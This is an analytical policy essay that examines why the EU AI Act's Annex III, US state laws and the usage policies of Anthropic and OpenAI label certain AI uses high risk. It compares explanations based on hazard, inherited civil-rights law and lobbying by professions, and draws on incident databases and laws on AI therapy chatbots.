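Business groups mostly accepted the list and tried to limit what it would apply to. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, supported the risk-based approach, but in *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) it called the proposed definition of AI too broad and warned about the administrative burden. DOT Europe (2021), which represents internet companies, asked for more focused definitions and a set procedure for amending the definition of high-risk AI. It also wanted to avoid impractical rules on training data.

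A narrower definition of AI reduces what the high-risk list covers in every area at once, so it can help a software company more than deleting an entry would. The Council of the European Union narrowed the definition a month after BusinessEurope published its position, to leave out more traditional software. The same draft exempted general-purpose AI from the Act's requirements. That exemption favoured companies, but it did not last. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators wrote separate duties for general-purpose models, and under the Commission's draft guidelines a general chatbot can now be high-risk. The timing of the narrower definition is consistent with business influence, but governments had their own reasons to keep ordinary software out of the law, including that they run such software themselves.

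Rights groups complained instead that Annex III made dangerous uses legitimate. Fair Trials (2022), a criminal justice campaign group, objected that a high-risk label explicitly permitted crime prediction and risk profiling, which it wanted the Act to ban. More than 60 organisations had already asked the European Commission to ban predictive policing and certain uses of AI in border control and in the allocation of benefits. The Commission considered and rejected these requests because it expected requirements for accuracy, transparency and human oversight to deal with the problem, and thought such systems could also do some good.

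For many of the policing and migration entries, then, campaigners got the high-risk label instead of the rule they wanted. CCBE sided with them on crime prediction, and in 2022 it joined Fair Trials and the digital rights network EDRi in calling for a ban. This looks a little like Yandle's alliances between moral campaigners and people with money at stake, but lawyers don't sell crime predictions, so it is hard to see how they would gain financially from a ban. CCBE did worry in 2021 that prosecutors would have better technology than defence lawyers could afford, but that concern was about fair trials for defendants as well as the profession's interests.

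### The Digital Omnibus and the draft guidelines

Legislators finished the list in 2024 but have since delayed the duties attached to it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment published in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026 and in force three days later, moved the start of the Annex III duties to December 2027. Paul Weiss (2026) describes the delay as a further grace period for compliance. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, the duties start in August 2028. According to Cooley (2026), the amendment also bans new practices, simplifies some provisions and clarifies scope.

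The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are late too. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026. The Commission released a draft on 19 May, took comments until 23 July, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably rely on them heavily when deciding thousands of borderline cases, because the list's entries are often only a sentence long.

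The European Commission draws fine distinctions in its healthcare examples. It classifies a public authority's system as high-risk if the system sends out mammogram invitations and checks in the process whether each woman is eligible for screening. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the high-risk entry, as long as nobody uses its output to decide who has priority. Both systems do administrative work. Annex III does not cover reading the mammogram, which is the part radiologists are paid for.

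### Medical AI and the product-safety route

Software that reads mammograms gets its high-risk label through the Act's other route, which covers products that need an outside assessment under older product-safety laws. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists these laws, including the EU's 2017 regulations on medical devices and on diagnostic tests. The medical-device regulation requires an outside assessment for most software that informs a diagnosis or a choice of treatment, so that software is also high-risk.

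Parliament had named medical treatments and procedures as a high-risk use in 2020. The Commission could cover most of them by pointing to the existing device rules, so they inherited their high-risk status without needing their own entry. The question of professional influence therefore also applies to those rules, which the EU tightened in 2017 after a scandal over faulty breast implants. That history suggests a concern with safety, though it doesn't rule out some influence by doctors on the details.

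The medical-device route has a gap because it depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose for the product. An app that claims to detect depression is probably a medical device, and therefore high-risk. An app that offers "emotional support" and makes no medical claims may be neither a medical device nor listed in Annex III, even if its users have the same problems and tell it the same things. If therapists had been able to shape the list to protect their income, they would have wanted the second app on it at least as much as the first.

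There is now a dispute over how directly the AI Act should apply to medical devices. For products in Section A of Annex I, which includes the device regulations, companies must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the older product rules. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly. Manufacturers follow only the older law until the EU next writes rules under it, when it must take the Act's requirements into account. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices and diagnostic tests from Section A to Section B, in a bill on medical devices that is separate from the Omnibus.

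The case for moving medical devices to Section B is mostly that it would reduce duplication. A company that makes software for detecting strokes already has to manage risks, provide clinical evidence and monitor the product after sale, and the AI Act requires overlapping documents. The bodies that assess devices are also short of staff, so extra work could delay useful products. The case against the move is that device law requires software to be safe and perform as intended, but the AI Act has more specific requirements for automatic logs, human oversight and training data that represent the people the system will be used on. If the EU moved devices to Section B and was slow to write those requirements into device law, patients would go without these protections in the meantime.

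How much this matters for patients depends on how often a tool passes a device assessment and then fails for a group poorly represented in its training data. It matters less for doctors' incomes. Doctors buy and use these tools, so they have reason to want them cheap as well as reliable. Neither section of Annex I requires a doctor to make or sign a diagnosis. National licensing laws and health insurers set such requirements, and moving devices from one section to the other would not change them.

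## American lists of consequential decisions and AI companies' own lists

American lists cover many of the same gatekeeping decisions as the EU's Annex III, but most of their wording comes from American civil-rights and privacy law. AI companies also write lists for their customers, and these matter more to professionals because they cover advice about a person's health, legal problems or money.

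### Where the American categories came from

The oldest categories come from federal laws that predate this kind of software. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination in employment and in federally funded programmes, which include most schools and hospitals. Congress added housing in 1968 and credit in 1974. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a company that turns someone down for credit, insurance or a job because of a report about them has to tell them so. Colorado's rule on explaining adverse decisions works similarly.

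State privacy laws later put these subjects into a single list. In 2021 Virginia and Colorado gave residents a right to opt out of automated profiling in decisions about loans, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, jobs, health care and basic goods. Colorado's 2024 AI law repeated some of the privacy laws' phrases almost word for word, including "financial or lending service". The 2026 law that replaced it takes its definition of "personal data", and part of its definition of "consumer", from Colorado's 2021 privacy act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's text.

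The bills of this period mainly addressed discrimination. Karl Racine, then attorney general of the District of Columbia, proposed a ban on discriminatory algorithms in education, employment, housing, and public accommodations and services, according to State AG Report's *AG Racine Introduces Legislation to Stop* (2022). Racine argued that algorithms reproduce illegal bias in services everyone needs, citing mortgages and car loans as examples. The bill, the D.C. Council's *B24-0558* (2021), refers to "important life opportunities".

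The table compares the main lists. The federal AI bill is the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which Congress never passed. It would have made companies assess the effects of automated "critical decisions".

| Category | Older federal law | Colorado privacy law, 2021 | Federal AI bill, 2022 | Colorado AI law, 2024 | Colorado AI law, 2026 | California's final rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
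| Employment | Civil Rights Act, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Employees only | Employees and contractors |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act, 1968 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loans and finance | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Fair Credit Reporting Act, 1970 | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes | Dropped from draft |
| Education | Civil Rights Act, if federally funded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
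| Health care | Civil Rights Act, if federally funded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government services | Civil Rights Act, if federally funded | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criminal justice | Civil Rights Act, if federally funded | Yes | No | No | No | Dropped from draft |
| Essential goods or utilities | Americans with Disabilities Act, 1990, in part | Yes | Yes | No | No | Dropped from draft |
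| Family planning and adoption | None specific | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Legal services | Americans with Disabilities Act, 1990 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Employment, housing, credit, education and health care are on every list, and federal law has covered all five for decades. This is what the inheritance explanation predicts. Most of the entries without such a long legal history, such as family planning, disappeared.

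### Who narrowed the lists

There is more evidence that businesses shaped these texts than that any profession did. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the 2024 law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). After they failed to agree, Polis set up a working group in October 2025. The group released a proposal in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The idea for the group came from the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*.

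The new law is easier on companies in several ways. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), another law firm's note, points out that the old law covered any output "capable of altering" a decision, while the new one covers only outputs that actually affect it. Companies must now give a rejected applicant a human review only if it is commercially reasonable, whereas before they had to if it was technically feasible. The employment entry now requires an employer-employee relationship, which probably leaves out many gig workers.

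Businesses want further changes. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, for at least a year to comply after the final rules come out and for a narrower presumption about when software influences a decision. Davis Wright Tremaine says a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay the law.

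California's privacy regulator also shortened its list, removing insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from its 2024 proposal in 2025 after business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom pressed it to narrow the rules. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses that California's privacy law already covers.

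California and Colorado treat human review differently. Suppose a bank's software scores loan applications, and a loan officer who understands the score looks at other information and can overrule it. California's rules don't apply to that software, because a person makes the decision. Colorado has no such automatic exclusion. ZwillGen thinks a company there could still argue that software has no material influence if someone independently reviews every output. Neither state requires the loan officer to hold a licence for this purpose.

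Professional influence would be easier to find in the exemptions than in the categories. Colorado, for example, exempts most organisations covered by federal health-privacy law, which spares many clinics the cost of complying. Health-care organisations may have lobbied for this exemption, but it also avoids overlap with existing rules, and it does not protect doctors from AI competitors.

### "Legal services"

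An entry for legal services sounds like something a bar association would ask for. It seems to have first appeared in this line of bills in the federal bill of February 2022, which covered "legal services, including private arbitration or mediation". The 2019 version had no list of services. It defined the "high-risk" systems it regulated mainly by their effects on people's privacy and legal rights. Racine's four areas did not include legal services either.

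The sponsors revised their 2019 bill after speaking with "dozens of experts, advocacy groups and other stakeholders", according to the press release *U.S. Sen. Baldwin co-sponsors Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022*, published by WisPolitics. Endorsers of the revised bill included Consumer Reports and the civil-rights group Color of Change. There is no sign of a bar association's involvement in the release, though a press release is unlikely to list every request. A California bill, AB 331, repeated the federal phrase in 2023, and Colorado's 2024 law shortened it to "a legal service".

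The legal services entry covers decisions about who gets a lawyer, and on what terms. Nextgov's *Democratic Lawmakers Take Aim at Discriminatory Private Sector Algorithms* (2022) likewise describes algorithms that companies use to decide whether to lend people money, rent them a home or provide them with legal services. If a legal-aid office with 2,000 applicants and enough lawyers for 600 uses software to rank them, a tenant with a low score may face eviction without a lawyer. Colorado's 2024 law would have given the office duties towards that tenant. It would not have covered a chatbot that drafts the tenant's reply to the landlord, because the chatbot doesn't decide whether anyone gets a service.

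If a company sold legal help through a chatbot and used personal data to decide whom to accept or what to charge, those decisions could have fallen under the entry, but the advice itself would not have.

The Americans with Disabilities Act, a 1990 civil-rights law, treats access to lawyers similarly. It lists lawyers' offices, along with banks, pharmacies and barber shops, among the places that may not turn people away because of a disability. The *AI Civil Rights Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, includes the "assignment of cases or counsel" among the decisions it covers.

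The entry would therefore have burdened lawyers, since law firms and legal-aid offices were the most likely users of such software and would have had to assess it and notify clients. A bar association trying to protect its members' income had little reason to request the entry and some reason to want it removed. Colorado did remove it in 2026, which ZwillGen found interesting but did not explain. Lawyers may have requested the removal, or it may have been part of a general effort to shorten the law.

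### What Anthropic requires

AI companies' usage policies are contracts with customers, so a company can change them without a vote or a hearing. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, an early comparison by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), sorted the risks named in eight government policies and 16 company policies into 314 categories. It separated "automated decision-making" from "advice in heavily regulated industries", which covered subjects such as law, medicine, accounting and finance. Both companies discussed here have since rewritten their policies, but the distinction is still useful because American laws on consequential decisions deal only with automated decision-making.

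Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from automating decisions about credit, jobs and housing, but allowed them to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice if a "qualified professional in that field" reviewed the content first and the business disclosed its use of AI.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* labels 11 areas high risk, up from seven broader categories, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Three cover legal, medical (including mental health) and financial advice. Seven others closely match the seven domains in Colorado's 2026 law, and the last covers immigration status and the outcome of non-criminal cases. The policy still bans use in criminal justice decisions.

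In all 11 areas, a qualified person must review the output before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must know that AI was involved. These requirements are looser than the 2023 ban for decisions about credit, jobs and housing, but the basic rule for advice has hardly changed.

A qualified person is someone with relevant training or experience who also "holds a license where applicable law requires one", so who qualifies depends on local law. An experienced tax preparer without a licence could review an AI-drafted return in the many American states where anyone may prepare returns for a fee, but a treatment plan would need a doctor's review almost anywhere.

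Some of the exclusions match the risk of harm fairly well. A business needs no human review to pay an insurance claim or grant a public benefit in full, since a mistake there doesn't hurt the claimant. This exclusion also gives human reviewers less work. General information is excluded too, so a chatbot can explain how eviction law works without review, but a lawyer may have to check an answer about whether a particular tenant's notice is valid. American courts use a similar distinction when they decide whether someone is practising law without a licence.

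Other exclusions help professionals who use AI themselves. In 2025 Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to output that reaches consumers and excluded business-to-business uses. The current policy exempts internal drafting, research and analysis, so a law firm can use Claude for most of its work without extra steps, as long as a lawyer reviews the final advice.

Anthropic's previous policy required human review for automatically generated content meant for publication, such as news articles, but the 2026 list omits this entry. The entries covering licensed professions stayed. Journalists are organised and could lose a lot to AI, but they don't need a licence to work in the United States. The change therefore fits an explanation based on licensing law, though a single deletion is weak evidence. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the year's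 changes to new capabilities, new patterns of misuse and feedback from customers, who presumably wanted fewer restrictions.

### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI's rules on advice referred to licensing from early on. Its 2023 policy prohibited using its models for the "unauthorized practice of law" or tailored legal advice that no qualified person had reviewed. In October 2025, a single policy for all its products barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". ChatGPT continued to answer medical and legal questions, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explained, although many users had concluded that it would stop.

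The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November and makes that clearer. It applies to people who build or offer tools that give others such advice, so someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash is not breaking the rule. It also forbids users to suggest that the AI has professional credentials.

OpenAI has a separate rule requiring human review of automated "high-stakes actions" in 12 areas, including housing, employment, insurance, medicine and law, but the reviewer does not have to be licensed. Several of the areas, such as migration, critical infrastructure and "product safety components", resemble EU categories more than American ones. The policy's ban on predicting crimes from personal traits or profiling alone is also very close to the EU AI Act's ban.

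The two rules can treat equally serious mistakes differently. If a landlord uses AI to reject a rental application, any suitable employee can do the review. If a start-up's chatbot tells the applicant whether the rejection was illegal, and the state reserves that advice for lawyers, a lawyer must be involved. The applicant could lose the same home through either mistake. Anthropic's policy applies one standard to both cases, and a licence is needed only because the law already requires one.

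### Liability, licensing law and lobbying

Lawyers who advise businesses mostly see the advice clauses as protection against lawsuits. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* described the 2025 revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all shifting liability to users. Anthropic's rule that the reviewer "remains responsible" for accuracy fits this reading. It is less certain how well such clauses work, because an injured patient may never have agreed to them.

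Licensing law explains the wording better than liability alone does. A company worried only about lawsuits could rely on disclaimers and wouldn't need to define who is qualified. A start-up that sells legal advice without a lawyer may be breaking state law, and its AI supplier would rather not be involved. OpenAI's advice clause applies only where a licence is required, so if a state let anyone give a particular kind of advice, the clause would stop applying to it there.

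The lists would look different if they were based only on how much harm bad advice can do. Bad advice about which wild mushrooms are safe to eat can kill, but giving it normally requires no licence, and neither company lists it as high risk. Anthropic does list personal tax advice, where mistakes usually cost money. Bad tax advice might do more harm in total because far more people need help with taxes, but neither policy gives figures for how often AI or professionals give wrong advice in any area.

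There is little direct evidence of lobbying by professions. Anthropic's review rule dates from September 2023, nearly two years before Illinois restricted AI therapy. Neither company credits a professional body with its clauses, though they might not mention it if one had asked for them. The companies also have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with hospitals and law firms, which are customers as well as possible competitors, so they could decide to leave professional advice to them without any professional association getting in touch.

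Professions may still have influenced the clauses indirectly, through the licensing laws that the companies follow. When a clause requires professional review, as Illinois does for treatment plans, professionals' time limits how much an AI company can sell. If a start-up's legal chatbot gave tailored advice in 10,000 conversations a day and a lawyer took five minutes to check each one, the start-up would need about 833 hours of lawyers' time every day, or just over 100 full-time lawyers. Few start-ups could pay for that, so most would have to stick to general information.

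The AI companies avoid a similar cost for their own chatbots, because no professional checks each answer. The difference is hard to justify by hazard alone, since the same wrong answer about a drug dose is as dangerous in ChatGPT as in a start-up's app. People might trust an app more if its maker sells it as a medical adviser, and OpenAI can monitor its own product more closely than a customer's. But the rule also burdens the start-ups that compete with ChatGPT for users, so it may help the AI company that wrote it more than any other incumbent.

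## Whether listed uses cause more recorded harm

If lawmakers label uses high risk because they are hazardous, listed uses should have done more harm, or more severe harm, than comparable unlisted uses. The main attempt to check a risk list against records of harm is the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review required by the AI Act. The Commission consulted national governments and the public, and sorted thousands of incident records. It proposed no changes to Annex III but identified several uses to watch.

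### How the Commission sorted 3,791 incidents

The records came from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to collect media reports of harm and near misses involving AI. The Commission used all 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Companies had no Annex III duties during that period, so the records show how listed uses performed without them.

Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. About 10% involved products that get the high-risk label through older safety laws, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission also set aside reports of harm that had not yet happened and incidents that the Act's transparency rules probably cover, such as deepfakes without a watermark.

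That left about 30% of the total, or roughly 1,140 incidents, for closer study. For about two thirds of these, the question was whether the Act bans the practice or should ban it. The other third, roughly 380 incidents or a tenth of the total, fell within the eight areas of Annex III.

The Commission then checked whether Annex III names the specific use in each of those 380 or so cases. It found that a "substantial portion" probably matched existing entries. Examples include facial recognition of suspects, software that scans CVs, and an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefits for fraud and led to needless investigations. It judged some other uses, such as cameras that detect traffic offences, less risky than those on the list because the consequences are usually administrative rather than criminal. The Commission gave no exact shares at this stage because the database's summaries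 were often too short to classify an incident reliably.

Listed uses have therefore hurt people, as expected under the hazard explanation. But the review does not show that they do more harm than unlisted uses, because the Commission sorted incidents by which law applied to them, not by how many people they hurt or how badly. It also had no figures on how much AI people use in each area. A tenth of incidents would be a large share if Annex III areas accounted for 2% of all AI use, but a very small one if they accounted for 30%. The Commission also did not publish a count of incidents involving services that professionals sell, such as legal advice, which would have helped to test the lobbying explanation.

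### Recorded harm that the Act did not clearly cover

Many recorded incidents involve political disinformation, mostly deepfake videos and images, which has no clear entry in Annex III. The area on democratic processes includes AI intended to influence votes, but the European Commission was unsure which deepfake systems this covers. It left the question to its guidelines and noted that disclosure duties, platform law and rules on political advertising already deal with part of the problem. The number of incidents was therefore not enough to lead to a new entry, even though no licensed profession was involved. The Commission's reliance on neighbouring laws fits the inheritance explanation better than the explanation based on professional incumbents.

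Sexual deepfakes led to a new rule much faster. The Commission found that the Act's bans did not cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, prohibits such systems. This ban follows documented harm and protects nobody's income, but legislators were already negotiating the Omnibus when the Commission finished its review, so the incident data may have had little to do with it.

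### Who answered the consultation

The Commission received 547 responses in June and July 2025.

| Type of respondent | Responses |
|---|---|
| Companies | 150 |
| Associations | 93 |
| Civil society organisations | 56 |
| Research institutes, universities and think tanks | 24 |
| Consumer organisations | 5 |
| Other organisations | 81 |
| Individuals | 138 |

The individuals included 35 independent experts, 34 providers of AI systems and 28 academics. Professional bodies had no category of their own. A bar association would probably have been grouped with trade federations as an association, so these totals don't show how much the professions took part.

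About 20% of respondents suggested adding uses or areas to Annex III. The Commission counted everyone else as satisfied with the list, including people who skipped the question, so support for the list may be weaker than it appears. Most respondents did not want to remove anything.

Many suggestions concerned additional gatekeeping decisions, such as screening tenants, setting terms for car or home insurance, and deciding who can get a phone or electricity contract. Others concerned debt collection and critical infrastructure. Among the recurring suggestions, mental health chatbots came closest to the work of a licensed profession.

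### Why the Commission did not list therapy chatbots

One government asked whether self-help therapy chatbots that fall outside medical-device law should be high-risk, and several consultation respondents raised similar concerns. The European Commission accepted that such chatbots could harm users' mental health, but decided to monitor them and gather evidence before considering a change to the list.

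The Commission's main reason was that other rules already apply. Medical-device law probably covers chatbots marketed for a specific mental health condition. The most harmful of the remaining chatbots may fall under the Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. A chatbot that recognises emotions may already be high-risk under a different entry. Companies must also tell users they are talking to a machine, which the Commission thought might reduce some of the risks.

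The Commission added that most other self-help chatbots fit no existing entry. This partly reflects the limits on its power to add uses, and the Commission does not have to review the eight areas until August 2028. We therefore can't tell from the decision whether the Commission considered these chatbots less dangerous than listed uses or had no category that fit them.

Professionals had a good opportunity to lobby here, because a government had already raised a plausible safety concern. Yet the Commission did not mention therapists' jobs or review by a licensed person in its reasoning. This is only weak evidence against the lobbying explanation, because therapists may not have asked for a label.

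Waiting for evidence of harm works only if the harm would be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records over-represent sudden, alarming events that attract legal attention. They undercount harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce a single event a journalist could report. The Commission also cited a lack of recorded incidents when it declined to list software for independent learning, where any harm might be just as gradual.

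The question is still open. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions as a possible topic for its work on 16 November 2026. The Commission's next review is due this year.

### Why incident counts do not measure hazard

Suppose a regulator wants to compare a listed use with an unlisted one but has only a database of press reports. The numbers in this table are invented, and the regulator can see only the row on recorded incidents.

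| | Software that ranks job applicants (listed) | Chatbot that answers tenants' legal questions (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10 million | 1 million |
| People harmed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of harms that the press reports | 2% | 0.5% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **40** | **5** |
| Harm per million uses | 200 | 1,000 |
| Human baseline, per million | 300 | 600 |

The hiring software has eight times as many recorded incidents as the chatbot, but the chatbot does five times as much harm per use. Compared with people doing the same work, the hiring software prevents 1,000 harms a year, while the chatbot adds 400. The chatbot figure assumes a baseline of 600 harms per million. If most tenants would otherwise get no advice, the baseline might be 1,500 per million, and the chatbot would prevent 500 harms a year with no change in the incident database.

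Existing rules make the counts even harder to interpret. If discrimination law has already forced employers to drop the worst hiring tools, a low rate of harm may be due to the law, and the tools could be less safe without it. The same problem applies to medical AI, because a dangerous device that fails its safety assessment never reaches patients, so there is no incident to record.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

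They then estimated how many such conversations took place and how often the chatbot responded badly, by encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. Relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Bad responses rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% to 33% as a share of relevant conversations. Someone who saw only the rise from eight entries to 77 would probably conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous to use.

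These estimates are rough. They take OpenAI's figures for how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning and how its models respond, and apply them to every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. The researchers' model gave only a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. A bad response may not lead to an injury, and the study did not estimate what would have happened to these users without a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues write that a full analysis would subtract any harm that AI prevents.

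California's self-driving cars allow a more direct test of press-based records, because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media coverage. Between 2019 and early 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for delays in reporting did not raise the correlation much.

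Journalists cover self-driving cars heavily, so coverage of less visible harms, such as bad advice about a debt, may well be worse. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, used software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of the incidents had only one report, while the most widely covered had 151. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, notes that AI incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Coverage may also fade as AI becomes routine, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, so a fall in recorded incidents would not necessarily mean that AI was getting safer.

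### What "risk" means under the Act

Even complete records would not settle which uses belong on the list, because the Act does not say how to combine the probability and severity of harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that even the probability depends on which event one chooses. Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm in one conversation in a million and has 10 million conversations a year. The chance of harm in a given conversation is 0.0001%, but the chance of at least one harm during the year is

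1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

A company that wants to avoid the high-risk label could quote the first figure, and a campaigner could quote the second. Gasiola and colleagues call the company's tactic "risk hacking". They add that a company could deliberately collect less data, since harms that nobody observes can appear to have zero probability.

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, as in the definition of hazard. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead considers severity first and treats probability as secondary, for example when a company claims the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. Under this approach, a use that could do very serious harm might belong on the list even if it rarely does any.

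That is a reasonable way to regulate rare disasters, but it makes the hazard explanation harder to disprove. If a high number of incidents supports a listing but a low number doesn't count against it, no incident record could show that the listing was a mistake. To make the explanation testable, defenders of a listing would have to say beforehand what severe harm they expect and roughly how often.

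Researchers also struggle to match incidents to the Act's categories. Zhang and colleagues had experts assign one of four risk levels to each of 2,285 incidents, then tested whether AI models would assign the same level. The models agreed with the experts only 50–54% of the time. One likely difficulty is that news stories often leave out what the maker intended a system for. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that purpose alone decides whether a system falls within an Annex III use.

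### What data a proper comparison would need

A fair test would compare a listed use, such as software that assesses housing benefit claims, with a similar unlisted one, such as software that screens tenants for private landlords. Researchers would need to know how often people use each system, how often it causes harm and how severe the harm is. They would also need the same figures for human officials and landlords. To test for professional influence, they could look for two uses with similar hazards, only one of which competes with licensed work, and see which one lawmakers restrict.

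Public databases cannot supply most of this information. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with the organisations that use AI, because their internal audits can show how often a system fails. Records of near misses would also help, since they include errors that someone caught before they did damage. For example, a hospital's records could show how many wrong AI readings a radiologist corrected, which would also help to measure the value of a review requirement.

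Official reporting will improve the data for some listed uses. Since 2 August 2026, makers of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices have had to report serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish these reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. California's law and New York's coming one apply only to a few leading AI developers, and only to catastrophic harms or major security failures.

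Mandatory reporting could also distort the comparison. If makers of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents and makers of most other systems don't, official records will show more harm from listed uses even if those uses are no more dangerous. Regulators could then take the higher count as evidence that the label was right, when the reporting rules that come with the label produced it. Collecting a sample of incidents from unlisted uses under the same rules would avoid this.

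Accurate counts could still mislead if the people who use a system differ from those who don't. Suppose users of a therapy chatbot harm themselves at three times the rate of other people. *Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests checking such results with a statistic called the E-value, which for a risk ratio *R* is

R + √(R(R − 1))

For a ratio of three, a hidden difference between the groups, such as severe distress, would have to be linked to both chatbot use and self-harm by a factor of at least about 5.4 to explain the whole gap. A link that strong is quite possible, since distress is a common reason to turn to a therapy chatbot. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot, a therapist or a waiting list would deal with this problem, but a trial with a few hundred participants could easily miss rare harms.

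## Health professions and the laws on AI therapy and prescribing

Two current American disputes help show why a legislature restricts one use of AI and leaves another alone, because professional associations have taken public positions in both. Incident records cannot show this. The first dispute is about chatbots that offer therapy, which several states have banned. The second is about Utah's decision to let AI systems renew some prescriptions and, since October 2026, issue a few new ones.

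### What the therapy laws forbid

The Illinois therapy act of August 2025 restricts therapists as well as companies. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping notes. The client must first agree in writing if this support involves recording or transcribing sessions. The therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or communicate with clients as part of therapy, and must approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

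The rule on communicating with clients is stricter than a requirement to review AI output. A psychologist who had clients practise exercises with a chatbot between sessions would probably break it, even if the psychologist read every message afterwards. This disadvantages therapists who would like to use AI to treat more people, and protects other therapists from competing with a colleague who could take on five times as many clients.

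The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It may therefore not cover a general chatbot that people talk to about their troubles but that nobody sells as a therapist.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A count on an app maker's website (Moen, 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*) lists six states with laws on AI therapy or mental health chatbots, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine.

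The totals depend on what counts as a ban. Nevada's law, signed two months before the Illinois one, mainly forbids companies to present an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah's 2025 law, unlike the Illinois law, lets mental health chatbots operate if they tell users they are AI and protect users' data. It also gives some legal protection to companies that file a safety policy and follow it.

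Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed AI therapy laws in 2025, and Colorado, Maine and Tennessee followed in 2026, according to The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026). Carollo and colleagues found that older licensing laws often spread between neighbouring states. None of Ruder's seven states borders another, so these bans probably spread another way. National news about chatbots and suicide could have spread them, as could national associations with a chapter in every state.

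Many more states have instead regulated chatbots that hold continuing conversations with users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that twelve states had passed such laws. New York's, California's and Hawaii's are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI, protect minors and have a procedure for users in crisis. They also forbid companies to pass a chatbot off as a licensed professional, but none of these duties requires a company to employ a therapist.

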